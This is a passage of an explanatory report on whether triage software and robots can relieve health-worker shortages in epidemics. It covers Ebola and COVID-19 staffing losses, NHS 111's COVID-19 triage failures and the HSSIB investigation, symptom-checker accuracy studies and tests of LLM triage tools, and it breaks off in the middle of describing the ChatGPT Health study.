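# Automated primary care and robots in epidemics: can they relieve health-worker shortages, and at what risk?

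## What do epidemics do to the health workforce, and which tasks can machines take on?

Automated primary care is the use of software to ask patients about symptoms, judge how urgent they are, advise on treatment and check on people at home. A patient's first medical contact, usually a family doctor, a nurse or a telephone line, would otherwise do this work. In epidemics, hospitals and governments have also used robots, many of them wheeled, to carry supplies, disinfect rooms or let a distant doctor talk to a patient. Interest in both rises during outbreaks because there are more patients and fewer health workers to care for them.

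### How an epidemic widens the staffing gap

Health systems are short of staff before any epidemic starts. The World Health Organization (WHO) expects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, compared with a current workforce of more than 70 million, according to its *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*. The projected shortage fell from 18 million in 2016 to 10 million in 2022, but WHO raised it again after progress slowed. A quarter of doctors are due to retire within a decade, according to CNA's *WHO flags growing health workforce gap as workers and patients age* (2026). A study described in ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026) gives a larger figure, 34 million, but it measured how many more doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists the world would need to reach a moderate level of universal health coverage.

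Africa has only 46% of the health workers it needs. Yet WHO Africa's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* reports that about 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024. Part of the shortage is therefore a lack of paid posts. Machines may not solve this problem, because a ministry that cannot fund nurses may also be unable to fund robots.

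An epidemic then raises demand for health workers while reducing their supply. Hospitals in rich countries routinely run close to full, so they have little room for extra patients, and the United States could safely treat only a few dozen Ebola patients at a time (Watson, Sell and colleagues, 2018, *Technologies to Address Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*).

Infection is the most visible way epidemics reduce the supply of health workers. WHO's *Health worker Ebola infections in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone* (May 2015) listed 815 confirmed and probable cases among health workers between January 2014 and March 2015. Of the 635 whose outcome was known, 418 had died. Depending on their job, health workers were 21 to 32 times as likely to catch Ebola as other adults. Nurses and nursing assistants made up just over half of the cases with a recorded occupation, but the count also included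 drivers, cleaners and burial teams. HICprevent's *Some Gave All* (2015) reported a later WHO tally of 869 infections and 507 deaths as of 17 June 2015. The two series do not match exactly because WHO took the 815 from individual patient files and its running totals from health ministries. The epidemic lasted into 2016, but new infections among staff had become rare by mid-2015.

In Liberia and Sierra Leone, infections among health workers peaked three to four weeks before infections overall. This timing made things worse, because hospitals were losing staff while patient numbers were still rising. WHO could seldom establish where a worker had caught the virus, but one likely setting was ordinary clinics, where staff unknowingly treated Ebola patients because nobody had screened patients on arrival. Health workers' share of all cases fell from 12% in July 2014 to 1% in February 2015 as training,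 supplies and safer practices spread. WHO does not claim to have shown that these measures caused the fall, but robots meant to protect staff need to be compared with them.

The numbers for COVID-19 are larger and much less certain. WHO's *Health and Care Worker Deaths during COVID-19* (2021) estimated that between 80,000 and 180,000 health and care workers (middle figure 115,500) died from January 2020 to May 2021. Governments had reported fewer than 7,000 deaths, according to the International Council of Nurses (ICN, 2021).

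Many more workers drop out without falling ill. A nurse who touches an Ebola patient without protection may have to stay off work for 21 days, the longest the disease usually takes to appear. Others stay at home because they fear for themselves or their families. During Congo's 2026 Ebola epidemic, ABC News' *Congo is running short of health workers* (2026) reported a lack of staff for treatment centres, and Scripps News' *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) reported violence against health teams.

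Staff who keep working also get less done, so a ward can be short of nursing care even when every nurse is on duty. They have to put on protective clothing before each trip into an isolation ward and take it off afterward, and taking it off carries its own risk. Hazardous-materials teams in the United States use two people for this step, according to *Ebola Robot Workshop at Texas A&M* (2014), a report from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR).

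### Triage, its two errors, and other terms

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Suppose a man with COVID-19 has dangerously low blood oxygen but does not feel breathless, which can happen with the disease. He answers no to an online symptom checker's question about breathlessness and is advised to rest at home. This is under-triage, which means sending someone who needs urgent care to a lower level of care or telling them to stay at home. If a woman with a cold reports a tight chest and the same tool directs her to an emergency department, that is over-triage, which means sending someone to a higher level of care than they need. She probably comes to no harm unless she catches something in the waiting room, but a nurse has to see her. Developers who fear under-triage will tend to set their tools to over-triage, which in a surge creates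 more work for the staff the tools were supposed to relieve.

Some triage software is rule-based, meaning it follows a fixed tree of questions and answers written by people. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can converse and give advice in ordinary language. Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician, who still makes the decision. Remote monitoring means regularly checking on a patient at home by message, call or device. Its usefulness is limited by how well cases are escalated, or passed from the automated tool to a human clinician.

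A telepresence robot is a mobile machine with a screen and camera that let a distant clinician see and talk to a patient. Teleoperation is the broader term for a person controlling a robot's movements from a distance.

Two sources of error affect the software in particular. Dataset shift is a change in patients, disease or practice that makes a tool less accurate than it was in testing, and a new epidemic can change all three within weeks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and many of these tools are intended for overworked staff, who have the least time to check.

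### The tasks

The table splits epidemic care into eight tasks because "care" is too broad a category for deciding what a machine can do. "Hands" means manual skill, and "presence" means that someone or something has to be where the patient, the room or the goods are.

| Task | Judgement | Hands | Presence | Tools tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Yes | No | Seldom | Rule-based questionnaires, LLMs |
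| Testing | Little, until someone reads the result | Yes | Yes, to take the sample | Swabbing robots, laboratory automation, drones that carry samples |
| Monitoring | When a reading changes | Seldom | Seldom, if the patient can report or wear a device | Automated messages and calls, home sensors, robots that measure temperature |
| Examining | Yes | Often | Partly | Telepresence robots, a few of which can press a sensor to the body |
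| Treating | Yes | Yes, for drips and injections | Often | Clinical decision support for the choice of treatment, a few teleoperated robots |
| Cleaning | Little | Yes, for wiping | Yes | Ultraviolet-light robots, sprayers |
| Delivering | Little | For loading and handing over | Yes | Hospital carts, drones |
| Recording | Some | No | No | Telepresence at the admissions desk, software that drafts notes |

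Software can take on triage because most of the information needed comes from conversation, and a cart can make deliveries because they require hardly any judgement. Treating a very sick patient is hard to automate because it requires judgement, physical skill and presence within the same few minutes. Most tasks also have some parts that are easier to automate than others. For example, a laboratory machine can process thousands of samples, but a person still has to swab each patient's nose.

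### Safer staff, saved hours and better care

A tool can reduce infections among staff, save staff hours, or give patients better or earlier care, and it can do one of these without the others. Supporters of these tools tend not to distinguish between the three benefits.

How much a tool relieves a workforce shortage depends on net staff time, which is the hours it saves minus the hours needed to supervise it, maintain it and handle the work it creates. A doctor who talks to an Ebola patient through a telepresence robot runs no risk of infection. But the conversation takes as long as it would at the bedside, so the hospital saves only the time for changing protective clothing, and care may be worse if the doctor can no longer feel the patient's abdomen. A cart that brings meals to a ward with no infectious patients saves staff walking time but doesn't reduce their risk of infection. Daily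 automated messages to patients at home may catch a decline early but also create work, because a nurse has to answer every alarm, including the false ones.

In economists' terms, a substitute does a task in place of a clinician, while a complement makes the clinician's work safer, faster or better. The telepresence robot is a complement because it does nothing for the patient without the doctor. Complements can be well worth having, but a hospital that has lost a third of its doctors cannot use them to fill the vacant posts.

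### What engineers and planners expected

Roboticists took up the problem during the West African Ebola epidemic. IEEE Spectrum's *Real Robots to Help Fight Ebola* observed that nobody had a robot ready for the crisis, just as nobody had had one ready for the Fukushima nuclear accident. In November 2014 the White House science office convened a workshop at four sites across the United States, linked by video. The official account, the White House's *Exploring Opportunities for Robotics to Aid in Disease Outbreaks* (2014), makes only modest claims for robots, although it also promotes a national robotics programme. It reports that participants saw ample room for low-tech fixes such as better equipment and better-designed facilities. It also reports that most robots that could help soon would still rely on human intelligence and dexterity, for example by letting an expert in a safe zone guide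 an aid worker in a dangerous one.

CRASAR, which hosted the Texas site, reported that treatment units had canvas floors, narrow doors and raised thresholds between modules, which catch wheels. It also warned that a family that has never seen a computer may find a talking screen on wheels overwhelming. Health workers in protective suits cannot repair a robot and have no time to learn a new one, so a machine has to fit the way they already work. The participants judged hauling contaminated waste and supplies more feasible than clinical work; they could imagine a robot changing a drip bag but were wary of letting one start a drip. They also doubted the value of coaching a worker by telepresence through the removal of protective clothing, because a second person who can physically help is more useful than a voice pointing out mistakes. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had written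 down what a robot for this work must be able to do, so manufacturers and agencies had no standard for building or testing one.

Four years later the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security surveyed technologies for biological disasters too large for governments to control. In the entry on robotics and telehealth (remote care over a communications link), Watson and colleagues wrote that these technologies could preserve medical expertise that would otherwise be lost to infection, stand in for workers already lost, let one clinician reach more patients, and move care into the home. In the longer run, robots might take samples, test them, diagnose, and give fluids or drugs, with or without a remote physician in charge.

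Watson and colleagues call their discussion of these tools in a catastrophe "highly speculative". They note that technical problems and the need for a physician at the other end of the line had held telehealth back, and that its use would have to grow dramatically before it protected a whole population. The need for a physician weakens the "force multiplier" claim considerably, because a doctor on a video link saves travel and changes of clothing but still sees one patient at a time. Only the autonomous robots envisioned for the longer run would escape that limit, and Watson and colleagues based their discussion of those on expert interviews and a literature review, with no results from an actual epidemic.

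*Combating COVID-19* (Yang, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), a *Science Robotics* editorial published two weeks after WHO declared a pandemic, proposed robots for disinfection, temperature screening, nose and throat swabs, blood draws and delivery. The thirteen scientists who wrote it, most of them roboticists, acknowledged that many of the applications under way in China were proofs of concept in limited areas, and that front-line staff were still directly exposed to the virus. They also warned that without sustained research funding, robots would again be unready for the next outbreak. They work in the field that would receive the money, but the record since 2014 supports their warning.

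One of the thirteen, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, counted how people used robots in the pandemic. *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, 2020) lists 203 uses found in press reports, social media and scientific papers up to July 2020, 46 of them in clinical care. Hospitals used robots mainly for telepresence between staff and patients (16 uses), disinfection (13) and dispensing meals and medicines (11). Across all settings, people teleoperated the robot in 105 of the 203 uses. Most of those robots were there to give a person a presence at a distance. Murphy's team therefore saw no prospect of full autonomy for them, and they will need an operator even if the software improves.

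*An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (Murphy, Amin and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller count of 338 uses in 48 countries from January 2020 to January 2021. Public safety, such as drones that patrolled for gatherings, accounted for 98 and clinical care for 85. Only nine uses involved a teleoperated robot touching a patient, for instance to take a swab. In 78% of cases, people used an existing robot for a job it already did. Newly invented robots and uses appeared in a short burst early on.

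Each "use" in these figures is a pairing of a robot with a job, so a machine on trial in one ward can count as much as a model at work in hundreds of hospitals. The searches used English keywords and favoured uses that journalists found striking. Some entries were probably demonstrations, and the reports rarely included how long or how well a robot worked. The counts are decent evidence of what hospitals were willing to try, but they don't measure how many infections the robots prevented or how many hours they saved.

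Murphy and colleagues concluded that a pandemic calls for a large supply of existing robots, and users who already know and trust them, more than for new inventions. *Medical Robots for Infectious Diseases* (2020), a survey of robots in health care, puts more weight on adaptability, since many of the machines it covers were first used in other industries. Either way, the preparation has to come before an epidemic. A nurse in a Liberian treatment unit in 2014 or a Lombard hospital in March 2020 would have had no time to learn a new machine.

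## Did phone and web triage algorithms handle the COVID-19 surge safely?

Triage software had one advantage over robots when COVID-19 arrived, because patients already owned the equipment they needed to use it. A health service could put a questionnaire on a website, or give it to newly hired call handlers, and reach hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. Few services tracked what happened to the people they had told to stay at home. The best figures come from Yorkshire, where telephone triage directed most callers away from urgent care, including about a quarter of those who later died or needed organ support.

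### How a rule-based tool reaches an answer

NHS 111 is England's telephone line for non-emergency health problems. In March 2020 the health service added a COVID-19 Response Service (CRS), which callers reached by dialling 111 and choosing the coronavirus option. Health advisors, who are call handlers and not clinicians, asked callers the same questions as the public website. England's patient-safety investigator, HSSIB (then the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch), later set out the rules in *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022).

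A hypothetical caller is 58, has diabetes, and has had a cough and a fever for five days. The advisor first asks whether she has a cough or a high temperature. Callers with neither are told they don't need to speak to anybody. She has both, so the advisor asks whether she is so ill that she has stopped doing all her usual daily activities. She has spent most of the day in bed but has made tea and fed the cat, so she picks the middle answer, that she feels ill but can do some of her usual activities. The advisor tells her to stay at home for at least seven days. She would have gone on to a clinician only if she had said she had stopped all of them. The script has no question about other illnesses, so the advisor doesn't ask about her diabetes.

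Singapore's national checker, a single web page with six inputs, would have given her different advice. It told users to see a doctor if they had any existing health condition, were over 65, or had had symptoms for more than four days, and to go to the emergency department if they had any breathlessness. Our caller meets two of these criteria.

Both tools follow fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same outcome. Anyone who reads the rules can see why the English script keeps this woman at home. But a fact the designers did not ask about cannot affect the result.

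The ordinary NHS 111 service uses a much larger set of linked question trees called NHS Pathways. Advisors ask first about signs of immediate danger, then about progressively milder problems, until the answers point to a level of care, such as an ambulance, a call from a clinician or self-care. The software does not diagnose the caller's condition.

### The trade between missed cases and relief

Suppose 10,000 people call and 300 of them need urgent care. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90% of the people who need urgent care, so it finds 270 and misses 30. If its specificity is 80%, it clears 80% of the 9,700 callers who don't need urgent care, which is 7,760 people, and sends the other 1,940 to a clinician unnecessarily. Clinicians therefore receive 2,210 callers, of whom about one in eight needs urgent care.

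The next table varies both rates. The last column is based on an assumed ten minutes of clinician time per caller. At that pace, clinicians would need 1,667 hours to take all 10,000 calls without a tool.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent cases missed | Callers sent to clinicians | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 75 | 1,195 | 199 |
| 90% | 90% | 30 | 1,240 | 207 |
| 90% | 80% | 30 | 2,210 | 368 |
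| 95% | 60% | 15 | 4,165 | 694 |
| 99% | 40% | 3 | 6,117 | 1,020 |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% while specificity falls from 80% to 60% finds 15 more people in danger but adds 1,955 consultations, or about 130 for each extra person found. That may be worthwhile when clinicians have time to spare. It is not workable for a service with only 400 clinician hours, because the 285 people correctly flagged will wait in a queue with 3,880 who did not need to be there, and this over-triage can delay their care.

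The algorithm in the row with 90% for both rates misses no more people than the one in the original example and creates much less work. To achieve this, designers need better information, such as a blood-oxygen reading from a clip on the patient's finger, because making the same questions stricter or laxer is not enough.

An epidemic also changes who calls. If another 10,000 people call out of worry and none is seriously ill, the original tool sends 2,000 more callers to clinicians but misses no more urgent cases. If the share of callers who need urgent care doubles from 3% to 6%, it misses 60 urgent cases per 10,000 callers.

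### Diverting patients or reordering the queue

All of this assumes a tool that diverts patients, so callers it rates as low-risk never reach a clinician. Other tools only reorder the queue. Clinicians still see everyone, but a patient whom the software wrongly rates as low-risk waits longer. Reordering is safer than diverting, but it saves hardly any clinician time.

Reordering a queue can still harm the patients it moves back. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled software that moves suspicious brain scans to the front of a radiologist's list. In the model, patients with the condition the software looks for waited much less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. The model has one radiologist and no epidemic, but the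 same mechanism would apply to any queue in which software recognises only some emergencies. A tool tuned to COVID-19 could push back a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Hospitals bought AI triage tools quickly in 2020. Quartz reported that Diagnostic Robotics, an Israeli company, signed more than 40 contracts in three weeks of March and April, when a single deal with a major hospital might once have taken six months. Daniel Cabrera, an emergency doctor at the Mayo Clinic, worried about automation bias and about errors no human would make. In Cabrera's deliberately exaggerated example, a smoker with high cholesterol arrives with a knife in his chest and complains of stabbing chest pain, and the software assesses him for a heart attack.

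### Boston's hotline and chatbot

Mass General Brigham, a network of 11 hospitals around Boston then called Partners HealthCare, built a tool to divert callers because its nurses could not keep up with calls to its COVID-19 hotline. The hotline opened on 9 March 2020. Within a week, more than 2,000 people a day were calling, the average wait peaked at 30 minutes, and up to half of callers hung up before a nurse answered, according to *Digital triage* (Lai, Wittbold and colleagues, 2020). Many callers were well and wanted advice on staying healthy. The planners feared that these calls were keeping sick people from getting through, and that those people might give up or go to an emergency department unannounced.

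The hospitals worked with Microsoft and with Providence, a health system in Washington state whose own screening tool had handled more than 40,000 people in its first week. The Boston version, a chatbot only in a loose sense, presented a fixed series of questions about symptoms and exposure on a web page, in English and Spanish. It applied if-then rules based on national guidelines and advice from the network's infectious-disease specialists. At first, callers heard about it in a recorded message while on hold. Later the hospitals put it on their website so people could try it before calling.

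People whose answers raised no concern received reassurance and written advice. The tool referred most others to a hotline clinician, who could send them to a drive-through testing site, a clinic for respiratory illness, a video consultation or an emergency department. The designers deliberately left complicating factors such as age and existing illness for that clinician to assess. This division of labour was sensible, and safer than England's, provided that the first few questions correctly identified the people who needed a clinician. The rules changed often with testing capacity and guidelines.

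Nobody can say how often those first questions failed. The chatbot collected anonymous data, so the hospitals could not link a user to a later admission or death. They also did not know whether people followed the advice. Lai and colleagues, several of whom built the tool, call it a success because use rose in March and April 2020. They report that nurses' conversations went faster when callers had already answered the questions, but give no figure for nurse hours saved. They say the tool was meant to filter out the large number of people who were worried but well, not to triage every patient perfectly. That is a reasonable aim in an emergency, but we cannot judge whether the tool was safe without knowing how many sick people it also filtered out.

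France tried a similar approach on a larger scale. Its health authorities had told everyone with suspected COVID-19 to call an emergency number, and in March 2020 a web application was launched to reduce those calls. It advised users to call if they reported breathlessness or a complete loss of appetite for more than a day. *Implementation of a Self-Triage Web Application for Suspected COVID-19* reports that users had completed 735,419 questionnaires by 2 April, and that 121,370 (16.5%) of these led to advice to call. The area's emergency call centres had logged 66,925 calls about COVID-19 in the 17 days before the launch, so the application advised people to call almost twice as many times as they had called in that period. Some of them would have called anyway, and some completed the questionnaire more than once. Still, a free questionnaire reaches people who would not otherwise have called,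 so even a modest referral rate can produce more calls than the tool prevents.

### Four deaths and the NHS 111 investigation

HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, first held focus groups with families who had called NHS 111 about COVID-19 in the first wave, then traced the calls of four men who died in April 2020. Health advisors, clinicians or both had told each of them to stay at home.

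Vincenzo, a 62-year-old with diabetes, fell ill on 17 March. The call log shows nine attempts to get through over the next nine days. Three connected, and after one of them a clinician rang back within an hour and advised him to stay at home and contact his GP (family doctor) if he got worse. When the family rang the GP, the practice told them to call NHS 111. He died in hospital on 1 April.

Ali, who was 66 and had diabetes and high blood pressure, waited 12 hours for a clinician's call after his first contact and 6 hours after his second. On the third call, on 9 April, the triage software recommended an ambulance, subject to a clinician's check. The clinician spoke to Ali and decided he could stay at home. He collapsed later that day, and paramedics declared him dead when they arrived.

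Patrick, a 60-year-old deputy ward manager with multiple sclerosis, had been working on a COVID-19 ward. His partner recalled that in three conversations, NHS 111 advised him to look after himself at home. A nurse he knew then told him to ring for an ambulance at once. He died on 19 April. The call companies could not produce any recordings or confirm that he had spoken to anyone.

The fourth man, Dr C, was 45 and had type 2 diabetes. A CRS advisor skipped the script, spent 20 minutes on hold with him trying to reach a clinician, and then gave him the number of a line that offered no clinical advice. A clinician called later that day. Dr C described worsening illness, laboured breathing and trouble sleeping because he could not breathe properly. The clinician recorded no difficulty breathing, prescribed an inhaler and antibiotics, and told him to call 999, the emergency number, if he had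 breathing problems. Dr C died on 3 April.

### Algorithm, capacity, routing and messaging

Most of the men's calls went through the ordinary NHS 111 service, whose software included a question about conditions such as diabetes from 13 March, so the lack of a question about other illnesses in the CRS script does not fully explain these deaths. Vincenzo, Ali and Dr C all spoke to a clinician, and each clinician also chose home care. Human judgement failed at least as clearly as the software did, although the clinicians were working by telephone, with a new disease and no standard framework for assessing it remotely.

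The algorithms still had faults. The health service updated the CRS script as the list of symptoms changed but never added other illnesses to it. Both services relied on callers to judge their own breathlessness, an unreliable sign in COVID-19. A language expert who listened to the recordings noticed that Ali struggled when asked whether he had a condition that would make an infection serious. A fixed script works worst for patients who are too ill to answer much, as Ali was by his last call, when the advisor had to repeat almost every question.

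NHS Pathways staff also had to rewrite their rules quickly, issuing 35 releases in 2020 compared with six or seven in a normal year. One update, on 31 March, corrected an error so that people over 65 would get all the questions about breathlessness. Another, on 22 May, added loss of taste or smell, four days after the media began reporting it as a symptom. Callers who mentioned it during those four days were told it was not a symptom.

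Capacity was a separate problem, and a bigger one for many callers. Weekly calls to NHS 111, previously no more than 350,000, reached 800,000 during March 2020. The service answered roughly half of the month's calls, which totalled about 3 million. The CRS opened its first call centre within a week and recruited nearly 6,000 advisors, who followed a script and could refer callers only to clinicians who were free. From April, more than 3,500 additional clinical staff, many of them retired GPs, worked through a national call-back list, where long queues also formed. They could book a face-to-face appointment only if a slot already existed.

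A recorded menu was supposed to send everyone with COVID-19 symptoms to the CRS. Families said they had chosen the right option but still reached the ordinary service, which could not transfer them to the CRS. HSSIB found no evidence that this worsened the advice they received, since the ordinary software covered a wider range of symptoms. But these calls added to the load on the ordinary service, which the CRS was meant to relieve.

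Public messaging discouraged people from trying again. On 12 March the prime minister urged people with symptoms to use the internet and not to ring 111. Advisors had been telling callers kept at home that "the problem can be safely looked after at home", but at the end of March the triage script was changed to "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home". The new wording gave the health service's needs, rather than a judgement about the patient, as the reason for staying at home. According to an accompanying document, more people had to be directed to home care as the situation escalated. Some people in the focus groups said that the stay-at-home message had made them reluctant to call back when they got worse.

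The change of wording looks like a decision to accept more missed cases in return for more relief, the trade-off shown in the table above. That may be right when hospitals are filling up, but HSSIB found no document that set a higher tolerance for risk among NHS 111 callers. Clinicians said the threshold for seeing a patient in person had probably risen without any specific instruction.

HSSIB formally recommended that NHS England, which runs the health service, require companies to record calls in future contracts for additional telephone services, and that it review the risks of relying more on telephone triage in national emergencies. The first recommendation matters because investigators obtained hardly any recordings of CRS calls and no data on CRS outcomes, so they could not estimate how often its script kept seriously ill people at home. HSSIB also suggested that services consider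 seeing callers with other illnesses in person when a virus is new, check whether scripts deter sick people from ringing back, and state openly when they are accepting more risk.

HSSIB received NHS England's reply to the second recommendation on 6 January 2023. NHS England promised to review risks with partners after a national emergency, as part of an established process for learning lessons. It gave no deadline and mentioned no change to telephone triage.

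### How many people did NHS 111 miss?

*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* provides a much better basis for estimating an error rate than four cases that came to light through grieving families. Marincowitz and colleagues linked NHS 111 calls from 40,261 adults in Yorkshire with suspected COVID-19, made between 18 March and 29 June 2020, to hospital and death records. Within 30 days, 1,200 of these adults (3%) had died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator.

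Triage had recommended self-care or a non-urgent assessment for 24,335 callers, and 310 of those were among the 1,200. Its sensitivity was therefore about 74% and its specificity about 62%. With the 10,000 callers in the worked example, a tool with these rates would miss about 77 people and send almost 4,000 for urgent assessment. The example's tool has much higher sensitivity (90%) and specificity (80%).

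Callers told to stay at home had a 1.3% chance of death or organ support, against 5.6% for those sent for urgent assessment. The triage therefore separated lower-risk from higher-risk callers, and it spared clinicians a great many urgent assessments. *NHS 111 reliably identified people with COVID-19 who needed urgent care*, a summary from NIHR, England's public funder of health research, presents the service favourably. But "reliably" seems generous, because a quarter of the worst outcomes were among callers the service had placed in its lower-urgency group.

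However, some of the 310 may have received good advice. COVID-19 often worsens a week or more after it starts, and only 56% of the deaths and organ failures came within seven days of the first contact, so a caller could have been well enough to stay at home at first and in intensive care ten days later. The better test for those people is whether they got through when they rang again. The study cannot cover people who gave up before anyone answered, and it does not count patients who needed oxygen in hospital but recovered without organ support.

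The most practical finding was that people were more likely to need urgent care if several calls had been made about them. The researchers asked NHS 111 to change its algorithms, and the improvements NIHR describes include flagging repeat calls and prompting advisors to explore the symptoms of people with diabetes more thoroughly. The calls about Vincenzo, Ali, Patrick and Dr C would all have been flagged as repeat calls.

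### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers could still test a service's questions when it kept no records. Early in the pandemic, one team entered the same 52 invented cases into the national symptom checkers of Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore's checker referred 88% of the cases to some form of health care, Japan's 77%, the UK's 44% and the American one 38%. The CRS advisors used the same questions as the UK checker.

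The US checker and the UK's 111 checker often told simulated patients with possible severe COVID-19 or bacterial pneumonia to stay home. The 111 checker gave this advice to a 72-year-old with a week of fever and cough, whom most doctors would want to examine. All four checkers tested failed to send a chemotherapy patient with a possible blood infection straight to an emergency department, although such a patient may need antibiotics within half an hour. HSSIB quoted the researchers' warning that the 111 checker could delay care for urgent illness if people used it as their only first contact.

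These percentages are not error rates among real users, because the researchers wrote many of the cases to represent serious illness, whereas most people who open a symptom checker have something mild. Singapore's simple rules would also send many people with colds to a doctor, and the study did not measure how that would affect clinics in a surge. Singapore and Japan reported lower death rates among confirmed cases than Britain and America, but the countries differed in testing and much else, so little of the difference can be attributed to the checkers without further evidence. The study does show that the UK and US designers had chosen a high threshold for sending people to a doctor, and that a cautious alternative was available at the time.

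Such tools also disagreed before the pandemic. Lai and colleagues cite a 2015 audit in which 23 online symptom checkers gave markedly different triage advice about the same standard cases.

### Whether symptom apps change where people go

Accurate triage advice relieves health workers only if users follow it. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom-assessment app within CUF, Portugal's largest private hospital and clinic network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Before and after the assessment, users stated where they planned to seek care. Using health records and surveys, the researchers were able to find out where 721 of them went.

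A third of users changed or settled their plans, or became unsure, straight after the assessment. The eventual shift in behaviour was larger:

| Where people sought care | Planned before using the app | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

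Specialists gained some relief and primary care took on much more work. Emergency visits were more than 50% higher than people had originally planned, although Cotte and colleagues refer to reduced emergency visits in their discussion. Some of the increase was probably good for patients, since doctors rated 72% of the emergency visits they reviewed as appropriate, and more than half of those were by people who had not planned to go. The increase still meant extra work for emergency staff, and the share of people who managed at home hardly changed.

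Among people who did not go to an emergency department, doctors judged 29.8% of the original plans and 64.4% of the eventual visits appropriate. The app's advice can account for only a small part of that gain. The share of users with an appropriate plan had risen by only about five percentage points just after they read their report, before they saw any buttons for booking care. The rest of the gain came later, when the app offered video consultations and same-day appointments and some illnesses had developed further. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these causes. Several of its authors work for Ada Health, although CUF's statisticians checked the analysis independently.

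People could enrol only if they agreed to share their report with a doctor, so the sample leaned towards those who wanted to see one. Among all the network's app users, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the assessment, so a tool like this may keep a few more people at home than the main results suggest. Cotte and colleagues also cite a randomised trial outside clinical settings in which a symptom app raised the accuracy of lay people's triage decisions from 53.2% to 64.5% without increasing under-triage.

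None of this took place in an epidemic. CUF's app could send a worried user to a primary care doctor the same day, but in a surge those appointments would be among the first things to run out.

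## Can conversational AI decide who needs urgent care?

The 58-year-old caller with diabetes stayed at home because England's coronavirus script had no question about other illnesses. If she had been typing to a large language model (LLM), she could have mentioned her diabetes unprompted and been asked about her blood sugar. Researchers have tested many LLMs on how well they judge urgency, but most of the patients were invented and none of the main studies took place during an outbreak.

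### What a conversation adds, and what it costs

A question tree can use only the answers its designers planned for, whereas an LLM accepts whatever the patient writes, in any order. It can weigh several illnesses at once, and it chooses its next question based on what the patient has already said. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), for instance, keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information. It asks about the gaps, summarizes what it has gathered so the patient can correct it, and only then suggests what might be wrong.

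However, an LLM's advice is hard to predict. The model builds its reply piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, so a detail that a doctor would ignore can change the advice, and testers can check only a sample of its possible replies.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In one case, the patient was thinking of suicide and had a method in mind. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 attempts, but in none of 16 when the same case included laboratory results and vital signs. Nobody would deliberately write a question tree that withheld the banner when test results were included, and anyone checking the tree would notice such a rule.

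Suppliers also withdraw models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt in August 2026 to repeat a few trials that had failed in March. Six could not be repeated because the service used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. NHS Pathways also changed its rules often in 2020, but its staff decided when, and they could compare the old rules with the new. A hospital that rents a model may be unable to choose when it changes or to compare the old version with the new.

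### Diagnosing patients on paper

The most impressive scores come from simulated cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that directs a commercial LLM through a diagnosis. It starts with part of a case, asks for more information or orders a test, and revises its diagnosis as results come back. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper on the system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency-department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

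An earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), compares OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, with and without the layer. The layer greatly reduced the cost but improved accuracy only slightly. On its own, o3 scored 78.6% at an estimated cost of $7,850, while with the layer it scored 79.9% at $2,397.

These large margins over physicians are for diagnosis, which is a different skill from triage. A system can name the illness correctly and still misjudge how fast it is progressing. Each of the journal's cases also has a diagnosis to find, whereas many callers in an epidemic have only a cold or are worried but not ill, and a benchmark without such people cannot measure over-triage. MAI-DxO could also order tests, which a person with a fever at home cannot. The physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, and a simulation cannot show whether patients get better or worse.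 Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

Another *Science* paper from 2026 came a little closer to practice by including the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. M3 Global Research, a market-research company, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, gave the right diagnosis or something close to it about 80% of the time across the study's tasks, more often than the clinicians did. Even for the emergency patients, the model relied on findings that someone had already recorded after seeing them.

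### How ChatGPT Health missed half the emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, directly tested how well conversational AI judges urgency. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and one with only symptoms and history. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to getting care, or adding a remark that might sway the judgement, which produced 960 messages. Three physicians set the correct answer for each case: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

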